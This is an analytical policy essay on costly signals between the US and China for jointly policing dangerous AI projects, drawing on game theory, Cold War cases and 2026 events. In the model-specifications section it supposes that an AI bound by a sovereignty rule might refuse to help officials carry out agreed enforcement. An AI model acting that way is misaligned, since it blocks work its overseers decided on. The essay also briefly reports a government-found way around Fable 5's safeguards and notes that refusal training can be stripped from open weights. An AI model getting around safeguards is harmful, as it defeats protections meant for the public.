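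The model probably overstates how hard recovery is, because its players care only about the current round. A patient government might risk enforcing again sooner. The model also assumes that nobody mistakes cheating for enforcement, but officials could easily do so if a reseller broke a ban quietly.

Technical failures would add to the confusion. Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, warns that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a coordinated attack, and that the speed of such systems would leave little time to find out. Similarly, if an automated chip-tracking system failed, one government might think the other had switched it off.

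Some misreadings follow a pattern. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) argues that leaders often judge an adversary by their own theories and needs. They sometimes ignore costly signals and give more weight to vivid personal impressions. Intelligence agencies rely more on the kinds of data they routinely collect. A president might therefore be swayed by a warm meeting while the agencies focus on counts of chip shipments.

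### Hawks, doves and the next government

Whether a signal is believed also depends on who sends it. Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, modelled two states learning over two periods whether they can cooperate, and found that moderate hawks are best placed to begin lasting cooperation. Voters are more likely to believe a hawk than a dove who says that a deal is safe, because they may suspect that the dove would have wanted a deal on almost any terms. But an extreme hawk may not want cooperation at all.

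Foreigners may trust hawks less than doves, although *To Agree or Not to Agree* notes that existing scholarship emphasises hawks' advantages in making peace. In a May 2021 study, 2,186 people in the United States read about a future Russian leader who closed one or five of Russia's seven Arctic bases. When the leader closed one base, about 30% of respondents wanted the United States to close bases too if the leader was a hawk, compared with about 46% if the leader was a dove. Respondents were also 31 percentage points more likely to think that the dove wanted peace, and this gap was still 28 points when the leader closed five bases.

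In a companion experiment's scenario, Russia was the stronger side in the Arctic and closed only one of its nine bases. Few respondents wanted to respond in kind, whether the leader was a hawk or a dove. So a leader's reputation may not help much if responding in kind would leave the other side in a weak position.

This suggests that joint enforcement would have the best chance with a moderately hawkish American president, who could defend it in Congress, and a Chinese leader whom Americans saw as conciliatory. A Chinese leader faces no competitive national elections, so he probably needs a hawk's advantage at home less. But the survey was about Russia and polled only Americans, so it is weak evidence about how Chinese officials would react to an American hawk.

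Even a trusted leader will eventually leave office, which is the type shift problem in practice. Fearon, whom Yoder quotes, argued that governments find it hard to tie their hands over long periods because leaders and circumstances change, and that this leaves sunk costs as the only feasible signals. The United States and China each have their own complaint about the other on this point.

Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, gives a Chinese account of how Washington's view of AI changed, from a general-purpose technology to a core technology of national competition and then to a national security priority. Xiao calls the change structural and lasting, not a short-term adjustment. A Chinese official who accepted that account would doubt that an American promise of cooperation on AI could survive the next change.

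Acemoglu and Wolitzky recount a 2022 speech by Lloyd Austin, then US defence secretary, at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an Asian security conference. Austin said that American policy on Taiwan had been consistent across administrations and that China's did not seem to have been. At the same conference, China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, blamed Taiwanese independence forces and outsiders for changing the status quo. Each government thus believed that it had kept to the old arrangement while the other side had not.

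Xiao also thinks the two countries understand trust differently. In Western security policy, governments expect to build trust gradually through rules and transparency, while in China's diplomatic culture trust is more often a condition for cooperation. If this is right, Washington could offer inspections to build trust, and Beijing could see them as a risk to accept only after trust exists. Beijing's refusal would then be weak evidence about its sincerity.

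### Signals with several audiences

A signal meant for a rival also reaches voters, allies and other governments. Hawkish voters may punish a leader for making a cooperative promise to an adversary, even if they would forgive the leader for breaking it.

Allies may punish a government that breaks a promise to another country, because they then doubt its promises to them. But this would restrain the government only if it needed those allies, they could realistically leave, and they disliked its turn away from cooperation. An ally that feared China might welcome Washington's decision to stop cooperating with Beijing.

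If Washington closed an AI laboratory in an allied country to reassure Beijing, the ally might wonder what else Washington would trade away. Beijing would run the same risk by abandoning a project in a friendly state. Harm to the alliance could make the signal more credible, but a sincere government might also decide that the alliance mattered more than its rival's trust.

Kydd suggested that leaders could reassure others by publicly supporting a pacifist ideology, because voters would then punish aggression. Yoder objects that this would also limit a leader's ability to act against hostile third parties. The objection is especially strong for joint enforcement, where a leader who had promised never to coerce anyone would be of little use.

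Secrecy would avoid some of these problems, but it would also give up the public promise that makes it hard for a leader to back out. Yoder notes that secret talks can still be costly signals, because a leak could anger the leader's public. That risk is greater for an American president with a hawkish Congress than for a Chinese leader who controls the press, so the same secret meeting would reveal more about the American side.

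### Can states know each other's intentions?

Some realists think reassurance is close to hopeless. Mearsheimer, in a critique of the political scientist Charles Glaser, denies that states can meaningfully signal their intentions to each other. Sebastian Rosato makes a fuller case in International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015).

Rosato argues that only a handful of people know a state's plans for using force, and they have reason to hide them or lie. A state's character is a poor guide to its intentions. Historians with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany wanted security or hegemony, and a state that only wants security may decide to get it by destroying a rival. A state's actions are not much better evidence, because great powers rarely disarm enough to prove their intentions and need offensive weapons as well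 as defensive ones. Even if a state could read another's present intentions, new leaders or new technology might change them. Rosato concludes that the United States and China are bound to compete intensely if China continues to rise.

*Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015) responded to Rosato's longer article on the subject. In his broader theory, Glaser argues that states can show benign motives by limiting their forces, accepting arms control or choosing defensive weapons. Kydd goes further. He thinks reassurance is possible at any level of trust, and concludes that when it fails, at least one side was probably insincere. That seems too strong, because in the worked example above, two sincere governments fail to reassure each other after a single mistake.

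Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, agrees that states can reveal their motives but argues that doing so usually makes them more vulnerable. Even when defence has the advantage, aggressive states would buy defensive weapons too, so a peaceful state would have to make large concessions to stand out. States can reveal their motives safely only if others can tell offensive from defensive weapons and neither kind has the advantage.

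Joint enforcement only partly meets Montgomery's conditions. Closing a dangerous company's accounts poses no direct threat to the other government, but a system for tracking chips could help either side spy on its rival. Closing accounts would be a much safer way to show sincerity.

The pessimists' argument matters less for joint enforcement because Rosato is writing about confidence about another state's plans to use force over the medium to long term. To join an operation against one company, Washington needs only enough confidence that Beijing will act against that company, which was 60% in the earlier example. Pessimism would rule out joint enforcement only if betrayal were so damaging that the required confidence was close to 100%, or if a partner's actions revealed almost nothing.

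Betrayal could well do that much harm in an operation that might decide which country leads in AI, but probably not in most others. It is also hard to believe that actions reveal almost nothing. *Against Optimism*, Rosato's reply to his critics, considers their argument that several weak clues can add up to a reliable one. The arithmetic supports the critics if the clues are independent. If sincere partners are 1.5 times as likely as insincere ones to take each of two actions, seeing both would raise Washington's confidence that Beijing is sincere from 40% to 60%. But if Beijing took both actions merely to avoid new American chip controls, the second would add very little.

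Patell and Guest also think that no single step would reassure rivals about a powerful American AI, but that several together might. Here too, the steps need to differ enough that one hidden motive could not explain them all.

Optimism about joint enforcement is justified only if a suitable signal exists, a sincere government can bear the losses from sending it, and its partner sees it correctly and attributes it to the right motive. These conditions seem achievable when the target is a single company with known suppliers. They are much less likely to hold when either government expects AI to change the balance of power before the operation ends.

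Governments can also cooperate while unsure of each other's intentions. In a later book, Rosato argues that the United States and the Soviet Union still mistrusted each other at the end of the Cold War. Even so, they carried out the INF Treaty.

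## Restraint at home as a signal

A government can show restraint at home in two ways. It can limit its own AI, for instance by capping the size of the models its military may train. It can also police the firms, suppliers and clients under its control before it asks its rival to act.

If Washington capped its own AI, Beijing would have less reason to suspect that joint enforcement was meant to remove competitors to American systems. But Beijing would learn little from the cap about whether Washington would act against a project that American investors profit from.

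The imaginary company from before trains a dangerous model on American and Chinese chips in a country friendly to Beijing. An insincere Beijing could cap its own military's AI and let the company carry on. It might even like that arrangement, since it could hope to get the finished model from its friends. If 50% of sincere partners and 40% of insincere ones would accept such a cap, seeing one would raise Washington's confidence that Beijing is sincere from 40% to only 45%. An order to Chinese firms to drop the company would be stronger evidence about Beijing's approach to third parties, because an insincere Beijing would want to keep that client. In the earlier example, a signal of that kind raised Washington's confidence from 40% to 67%.

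Each government has more power over the private AI companies in its own country than over any other third party, so if it fails to act against them, it can't easily claim that it was unable to.

### Why a home policy can inform a rival

In Kydd's game, a government that enforces first risks being exploited, so even a sincere one may hold back when trust is low. Political scientists have recently extended this kind of game to domestic policy. Their main idea is payoff independence, the extent to which a government gets the same result from a policy whatever its rival does. For example, the result of cutting missiles depends heavily on whether the rival cuts too, while the result of welfare reform hardly depends on the rival at all.

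Suppose a sincere government gets 1 if both sides enforce and nothing if both cheat. It loses 0.9 if it enforces alone and 0.1 if it cheats a partner that enforces. Now let a share b of its payoff be independent, so that it receives this share as if its partner had enforced. If the government is certain that its partner will cheat, enforcing brings b − 0.9(1 − b) and cheating brings −0.1b. Enforcing is better when b is above 0.45. In general, with s for the loss from enforcing alone and t for the payoff from cheating a partner that enforces, the condition is

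b > s / (1 + s − t).

Above this level, a sincere government acts even if it does not trust its partner at all. At b = 0.6, it would get 0.24 from enforcing against a certain cheat and lose 0.06 by cheating. An insincere government, which gets 1.5 from cheating a partner that enforces, would also get 0.24 from enforcing but 0.9 from cheating, so it would enforce only to win trust that it could exploit later. If the later round is as important as the first and fully dependent, this is worthwhile only when the insincere government is more than about 40% confident that its partner is sincere. Home policies therefore best distinguish sincere governments from insincere ones when the governments trust each other least.

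They also make it easier to choose the size of the first step. In Kydd's game with 10% trust, the first round had to matter between a fifth and a quarter as much as the second. Once a choice is independent enough, the size of the step has no upper limit, because a sincere government would make that choice however much was at stake. Osgood's advice to begin with small steps is therefore unnecessary. The step still has to be large enough that an insincere government would refuse to take it.

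All this assumes that a government's preferences at home correlate with its preferences abroad. A rival learns nothing about a government's foreign policy from its speed limits, for example. Survey experiments suggest that some domestic choices affect a country's reputation abroad about as much as whether it fought in an earlier crisis, but that is a reputation for toughness, which is different from one for cooperation.

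Restraint at home can be a useful signal even if it is only loosely linked to sincerity. Suppose 80% of sincere partners and 50% of insincere ones would close a dangerous project run by one of their own national champions. Seeing Beijing do so would raise Washington's confidence that Beijing is sincere from 40% to about 52%. That is enough for the two-step version of the operation against the company, which requires about 45%, but not for the whole operation, which requires 60%. Parallel action of the sort MacCarthy and Schonander recommend can therefore give a rival evidence of sincerity, if sincere and insincere partners would differ on the policy.

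### Evidence from Moscow and Seoul

Gorbachev's domestic reforms began to change Western minds before the INF Treaty, which Kydd treats as the first important costly signal of the period. In 1986 Gorbachev released the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov from internal exile. George Shultz, then US secretary of state, later wrote that this impressed some of Gorbachev's most severe sceptics. Exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from 1,000 in 1986 to 80,000 in 1988. Jack Matlock, who became the US ambassador in Moscow, thought that the Soviet foreign minister's changing attitude to human rights did the most to convince Shultz that the two men had compatible goals.

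These reforms had the independence the theory requires. Soviet leaders wanted more openness mainly to reduce corruption and make the economy work better, and the West could do little to spoil those gains. The reforms were also drastic. A senior CIA analyst recalled that sceptics could argue until the autumn of 1988, but not afterwards, that the system would drift back to its old ways.

In South Korea, repression had a similar effect. After Park Chung-hee took power in a coup in May 1961, American officials suspected him because of his past Communist ties. Washington held back recognition and aid while Park cracked down on Communists and reorganised the economy. By October the US ambassador was writing that the new government "offers much hope", and President Kennedy received Park at the White House soon afterwards. Park was able to move first and alone because he wanted those policies anyway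 and was fairly sure that Washington would support an anti-Communist government.

Scholars chose these two cases to illustrate the theory, so the cases support it only modestly. Gorbachev's reforms overlapped with his arms concessions, and much of the evidence comes from officials' recollections. Everyone also understood why the domestic policies mattered. The Cold War was partly about Communism, so Moscow's treatment of dissidents and Seoul's treatment of Communists bore directly on what Washington cared about. A domestic AI policy would need an equally clear connection to third parties. Each actual measure can be judged by whether an insincere partner would also have taken it.

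### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the same underlying model with some safeguards removed). The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

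An insincere Washington could easily have issued the same order, even though it looks like a government policing a powerful firm at home. The order restricted access by nationality, as a government that simply wanted to keep a technology from its rivals would have done. Its terms would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but not a Chinese hospital. Americans lost access only because of the way Anthropic complied.

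It is also unclear how dangerous the models were. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company said that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could match what the government had seen. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, Washington left the same capability available elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of stopping dangerous AI wherever it appears.

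Beijing could find other motives for the order. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) reports that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. An unnamed official told Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the company's response to concerns about the release had led to the order. Whichever account is right, the order hurt a company that the administration was already fighting, so Beijing could learn less from it than from the same order against a company Washington favoured.

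Chinese commentary saw the order as an act of rivalry. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, an opinion piece in the state newspaper China Daily, compared it to Cold War tactics and called the use of export controls on AI naive and futile. The day after the order, China's commerce ministry protested against new American "military company" labels for Chinese firms, accusing Washington of using national security as a pretext to hold them back (Bloomberg Government, *China Rebukes US Over 'Military' Labeling of Its Top Firms*, 2026). Chinese officials had little reason to read an order against foreigners more kindly when national security had just been cited against Chinese companies.

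Anthropic received the order at 5.21 in the afternoon and announced its compliance that evening. So if an American cloud firm ever kept serving a dangerous project abroad, Beijing would have good reason to suspect that Washington could stop it.

A more telling measure would apply to every developer and user, under a test the government published in advance. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) notes that the order came only ten days after President Trump set up a voluntary system for vetting models before release. Anthropic asked for a legal process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Such a process would help Beijing as well as American companies by making it easier to tell whether an order was about danger or about China.

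### China's rules and open-weight models

China regulates AI at home much more heavily than the United States does. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes how China built a system of mandatory registration and testing over four years without dramatically slowing innovation. The first rules were meant to keep AI from disrupting the state's control of information. Later rules cover companion chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated content, and officials are now writing safeguards for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

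Beijing would have wanted most of these rules even if it were insincere, because they protect the Chinese state and Chinese users, and none of them requires it to give up a client abroad. But they do show that Beijing can regulate its AI companies. A government that can make companies register and test a chatbot could probably also make them report which foreign projects rent their computing power. If Beijing later told Washington that it couldn't find out, these rules would make that excuse less believable.

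Sheehan thinks Washington should walk away if China offers safety measures only in exchange for looser chip controls. Signalling theory gives some support to this advice, because a safety measure that Beijing adopted in exchange for chips would mainly show that it wanted the chips.

Limits on open-weight models would affect third parties more directly. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so anyone can download it, run it on their own chips and train away its safeguards. No government can recall it afterwards. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not by themselves stop a company from publishing weights for people abroad to use. Neither government is known to have a general ban on publishing weights.

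Suppose Beijing required a safety test before any Chinese company could publish a model's weights, and blocked a popular model that failed. Chinese companies would lose foreign users, and Beijing would lose some of the influence that free models bring. A sincere Beijing might accept these losses to keep the model from terrorists and criminals, but an insincere one could get around them by blocking the public release and quietly giving the weights to a friendly laboratory. Washington would therefore need some assurance about private transfers before it drew much comfort from the rule.

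A Chinese limit on open weights would reveal more if Beijing adopted it while Chinese models were behind than if it waited until they were ahead. A company that trails its rivals has a strong reason to give its models away, because openness wins it users it couldn't win on quality, but once it leads, it has a commercial reason to keep them closed. The same holds for an American limit on any company that is trying to catch up.

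### Chip smuggling

Both governments have acted against smugglers of advanced chips, and in each case they also had a selfish reason to do so.

In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The following month the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. On the same day, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China.

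These prosecutions show that Washington will punish American firms for breaking its export rules, as joint enforcement would require. But because the chips were going to China, Washington would have prosecuted the same people just as vigorously if it were insincere and wanted to exploit any cooperation with Beijing. Beijing would learn much more from an American case against a reseller that had supplied a dangerous project in an allied country, particularly if no Chinese customer was involved.

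China's record has the same weakness. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese customs officers were inspecting shipments at major ports for Nvidia chips, at first to make sure that Chinese companies stopped buying models designed for the Chinese market, and later to catch smuggled chips as well. The inspections happened to help American export controls, but they also helped Chinese chipmakers, whose products Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy instead. Washington would learn more if Chinese customs officers stopped exports of Chinese chips to the laboratory of a government friendly to Beijing.

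On 31 May 2026 the US Commerce Department confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. The requirement dates from November 2023, and Crowell & Moring (2026) explains that the department was clearing up an ambiguity left when it dropped a later rule. According to Quartz (2026), the question was whether Chinese AI companies had been able to get such chips through operations in countries like Malaysia.

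One American measure does point towards shared policing. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's export control office, BIS, opened a way for companies to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, including that the Chinese buyer have export compliance procedures and check its own customers. Buyers who did this seriously would be helping to keep American chips away from third parties, but a buyer could also fill in the forms without checking anyone. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s, AsiaOne reported, so few Chinese companies have had to show whether they would carry out the checks.

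### The curbs before the Shenzhen summit

On 16 November 2026, three days before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American AI technology. The rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. The department cited a high risk that sellers in those countries would divert the chips to China.

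The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, meaning the use of American law to control what people do in other countries. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that he said the rule broke common understandings between the two sides and interfered with normal trade between China and other countries. He promised that China would take necessary measures to protect its interests.

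Washington could argue that the rule polices third parties, since it requires companies in five countries to account for their chips. The argument has some merit. An official who can refuse chips to a data centre in Malaysia because it may pass them to China could also refuse them because the centre hosts a dangerous project. Joint enforcement would need this kind of licensing power.

However, the rule gives Beijing very little evidence that Washington is sincere, because a government that wanted to stay ahead of China would have issued it whether or not it was sincere. Bessent made the rivalry explicit after the summit when he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. A government can hold that view and still be sincere about terrorist groups or reckless start-ups, but a rule that names China as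 the danger doesn't show Beijing that it is.

The rule also gives Chinese officials more reason to suspect that an American request to close a foreign data centre is really aimed at a Chinese customer. Washington could reduce that suspicion by first using its new powers against a project with American investors and no Chinese link.

The date is also suspicious, though it may not have been a message to China. Bessent had disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions after a scandal at Nvidia, so the timing could reflect an argument inside the administration. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the curbs would test the fragile détente. Washington had loosened controls on chip sales in January and tightened them in November, and either step alone would have given Beijing a misleading picture of American policy.

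Beijing also cannot easily separate American safety concerns from American rivalry, since the same people often voice both. In September 2026, its foreign ministry rejected a call by Anthropic's chief executive for Washington to curb China's AI capabilities, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

### Respect for sovereignty in model specifications

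As one way to reassure rivals, Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the model specifications of American AI systems. A model specification describes how a developer intends an AI system to behave, and the developer trains the system to follow it. The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, its first joint statement with the People's Republic of China. The proposal resembles "treaty-following AI", the idea of building systems that obey international agreements.

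Patell and Guest think that this would send a signal even if Americans could get around the specification fairly easily, and a stronger one if institutions made the wording hard to remove. This seems to overrate the weaker signal, because an insincere government could approve the wording today and delete it once it had the power it wanted. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also easily undo its training to refuse requests, so Beijing would need to know which model the US military was running.

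Private companies write these documents, which further complicates the message. Chinese observers may not distinguish sharply between American companies and the American state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers consistently linked Google DeepMind's Go-playing system to US state power. Yet Anthropic's quarrel with the military suggests that a company's limits may not reflect its government's views. Anthropic hurt its own interests by refusing certain uses, and the government punished it for refusing. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the company was restrained and that the US government disliked restraint.

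The proposal could also interfere with enforcement. A model that applied the rule on sovereignty strictly might refuse to help American officials disable a data centre in a country that objected. The specification would need an exception for agreed enforcement, and Beijing would want to know who could invoke it. If Washington alone could declare a project dangerous, the exception would remove most of the reassurance. Requiring both governments' consent would make the reassurance more believable, but it would also let each government veto action against its own clients.

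### The renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

Two earlier cases show how rivals have responded when the United States limited itself first. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the military to dispose of its stocks and confined research to defence. The military destroyed the stocks over the next few years.

Nixon gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and little use for biological ones, and it stood to gain if poorer states decided that they could do without biological weapons too. It might well have made the same choice even if it had been insincere about restraint.

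The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which provided for no inspections. It then built up a huge secret programme, much of it hidden inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Ken Alibek, one of its former senior managers, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement and assumed that the Americans were hiding their work better.

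So the Soviet scientists did not believe that the United States had kept its word, although it had, and the Soviet Union went years without being caught breaking its own. Both happened because a biological weapons laboratory looks much like a medical one, and neither side could check whether the other had stopped. A government that shut down its own secret AI project would face similar disbelief, because it would have to prove that nothing remained. It could more easily show that it had cut off a foreign client, because the client, the host government and the suppliers who lost the business would all notice at once.

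### The moratorium on anti-satellite tests in 2022

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris in orbit. The following April the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of such missiles and invited other countries to do the same. The UN General Assembly backed the idea by 155 votes to 9 in December 2022, and 36 other countries had made the same promise by the end of 2023.

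Those figures are less impressive because nearly all the followers gave up nothing by making the promise, since they had no such tests to cancel. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have ever destroyed a satellite with such a missile, and none of the last three joined. Russia and China voted against the UN resolution, and India abstained.

The American promise was not a very costly signal either. The United States gains a great deal from clean orbits because it depends on satellites more than any other country, and it kept missiles that could hit a satellite in a war. It could easily have made the promise even if it were insincere. The promise may still have been good policy, because it makes the next country to fill an orbit with debris look worse, but it gave Moscow and Beijing little reason to change their view of American intentions.

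An American pledge on AI could attract a similar group of signatories. Their number would mean little unless they included China and the countries where a dangerous project could get chips, electricity and money.

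## Talks, incident warnings and transparency as signals

A government gives up very little by agreeing to talk about AI, but it can give up a great deal by telling a rival that one of its own systems has failed or by letting the rival's experts look inside its data centres. By December 2026 Washington and Beijing had held talks and agreed to hold more, but neither seems to have made either kind of disclosure.

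### From Geneva to Beijing

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024 and achieved little. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Washington sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, adds that the Chinese delegates wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

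Neither government gave anything up by attending the talks. Even an insincere government had a reason to go, since Beijing could argue against chip controls and Washington could find out what Chinese officials knew. The choice of delegates suggested what each government hoped to get from the talks, but not what it would do about a third party's project.

Later that year, the Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons required just as little sacrifice from either side. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the two sides negotiated when and in what setting to announce the policy, not whether to follow it.

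At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent announced the "protocol" for keeping the most powerful models away from nonstate actors. No other official proposal has come as close to joint enforcement. It could have been a costly signal if, for example, it had obliged each government to make its cloud firms check their customers. But five days later China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, note that Bessent expected discussion of the protocol to start within four to eight weeks. The first AI talks took place about four months later.

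Bessent also gave Chinese officials reasons to doubt his motives. He told CNBC that he didn't think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead, and that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the models and "roll those out to the world" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Around the same time, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Bessent said he didn't know about the approvals, but outsiders couldn't rule out that they had helped persuade China to hold the talks.

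### The September agreement

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. This agreement is the seventh of eight points in China's published list of outcomes, which CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) reproduces.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced the same two things under other names, a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the difference may only be a preference in wording. But the term could also give either government an excuse not to report an incident. If a fairly simple hacking tool caused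 a serious one, an official could say that the tool wasn't "super intelligence".

China's list leaves out Bessent's protocol and nonstate actors. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Wang's phrase could cover third parties, but it doesn't commit either government to a particular step.

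Creating a channel commits neither government to much, since either can leave it unused. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University sees this as an advantage. He told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that the two sides don't need strategic trust to set one up and only have to acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities. This is a good reason to have a channel, but it also means that agreeing to one reveals little, because an insincere government shares those vulnerabilities too.

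### The missing November round

The November round of the dialogue may not have taken place. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson was asked when it would be held and who would attend, and referred the question to the responsible department (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*). On 17 November EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that the governments still hadn't announced a date. A caption in a Caixin opinion piece published a week later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round as due that month.

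By early December neither government seems to have announced a separate round or published results from one. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) reports that Bessent had said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. Officials may therefore have counted their conversations there as a round.

A missed meeting can be more informative than one that goes ahead. Suppose Washington is 40% confident that Beijing is sincere, and that 95% of sincere governments and 85% of insincere ones would attend such a round of talks. Washington's confidence would rise to only 43% if Beijing attended, but fall to 18% if it refused. But outsiders don't know whether either side refused, and a crowded summit is an innocent reason for delay.

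### The Shenzhen pledge

AsiaOne quotes Bessent describing the leaders' Shenzhen agreement on military AI in two ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and also that AI shouldn't act alone in "major military actions".

These are very different promises. To keep the first, a navy would have to stop its ships from shooting down incoming missiles automatically, and it could lose ships and sailors as a result. It could keep the second without changing anything, since no government wants a machine to start a war on its own. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. Checking it would be hard in any case, because a foreign observer can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or just approved whatever the system recommended.

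The pledge also covers only the two countries' own armed forces, so, like a cap on military AI, it shows little about how either government would treat a third party.

### A warning that only a sincere government would send

A warning through the incident channel could reveal much more than these agreements. Suppose Beijing has publicly banned Chinese cloud firms from serving the imaginary company that trains a dangerous model on American and Chinese chips. Chinese investigators then discover that one firm has ignored the ban and that criminals have stolen the finished model from its servers. Washington does not yet know about either.

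If Beijing warned Washington, American power companies could prepare for attacks, and American investigators could help find the thieves. Suppose this help is worth 1 to Beijing, and it loses 2 from the embarrassment of admitting that the ban was broken. An insincere Beijing, which has been secretly protecting the company, would lose another 4 because the warning would expose the project and end it.

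If Beijing says nothing, Washington will find out anyway with probability q. Beijing would then suffer the same losses, get no help and lose Washington's trust. As in an earlier example, that trust is worth 5 to a sincere government and 3 to an insincere one.

| | Payoff from warning | Average payoff from silence | Warns if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sincere Beijing** | 1 − 2 = −1 | −(2 + 5)q = −7q | 1/7, or 14% |
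| **Insincere Beijing** | 1 − 2 − 4 = −5 | −(2 + 4 + 3)q = −9q | 5/9, or 56% |

With a 30% chance of discovery, a sincere Beijing would lose 1 by warning and an average of 2.1 by staying silent, so it would warn. An insincere Beijing would lose 5 by warning and an average of 2.7 by staying silent, so it would stay silent, and the warning would fully distinguish the two types.

An admission would distinguish a sincere Beijing from an insincere one only if the chance of discovery were between 14% and 56%. Below that range even a sincere Beijing would keep quiet, and above it an insincere one would also confess. A government therefore deserves little credit for admitting something its rival was about to discover.

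The Soviet Union made an admission of that kind after the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986, but Moscow announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation. The announcement was poor evidence of Soviet openness because the radiation was already known abroad. It also came too late to help people the fallout had already reached.

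How a government responds to warnings affects whether it receives any. Suppose Washington would respond to the theft with new chip controls, a loss of 3 for Beijing, whether Beijing reported the theft or Washington discovered it. A sincere Beijing would then warn Washington only if the chance of discovery were above 40%. At 30% it would stay silent, because Washington's policy would give even an honest partner a reason to hide its failures. American officials would do better to punish concealment more heavily than the failure itself, and Chinese officials should do the same when the failure is American.

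The government that receives a warning could also exploit it. If Beijing described how the thieves got in, Washington could use the same weakness to enter Chinese networks, or leak news of the breach to embarrass Beijing. Keeping the information confidential and helping with repairs would be a modest signal of American sincerity, even before the two governments acted together against the thieves.

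### Which incidents to report, and to whom

The governments haven't said publicly which incidents they would report, who would answer a warning or what should happen next. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, argues that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

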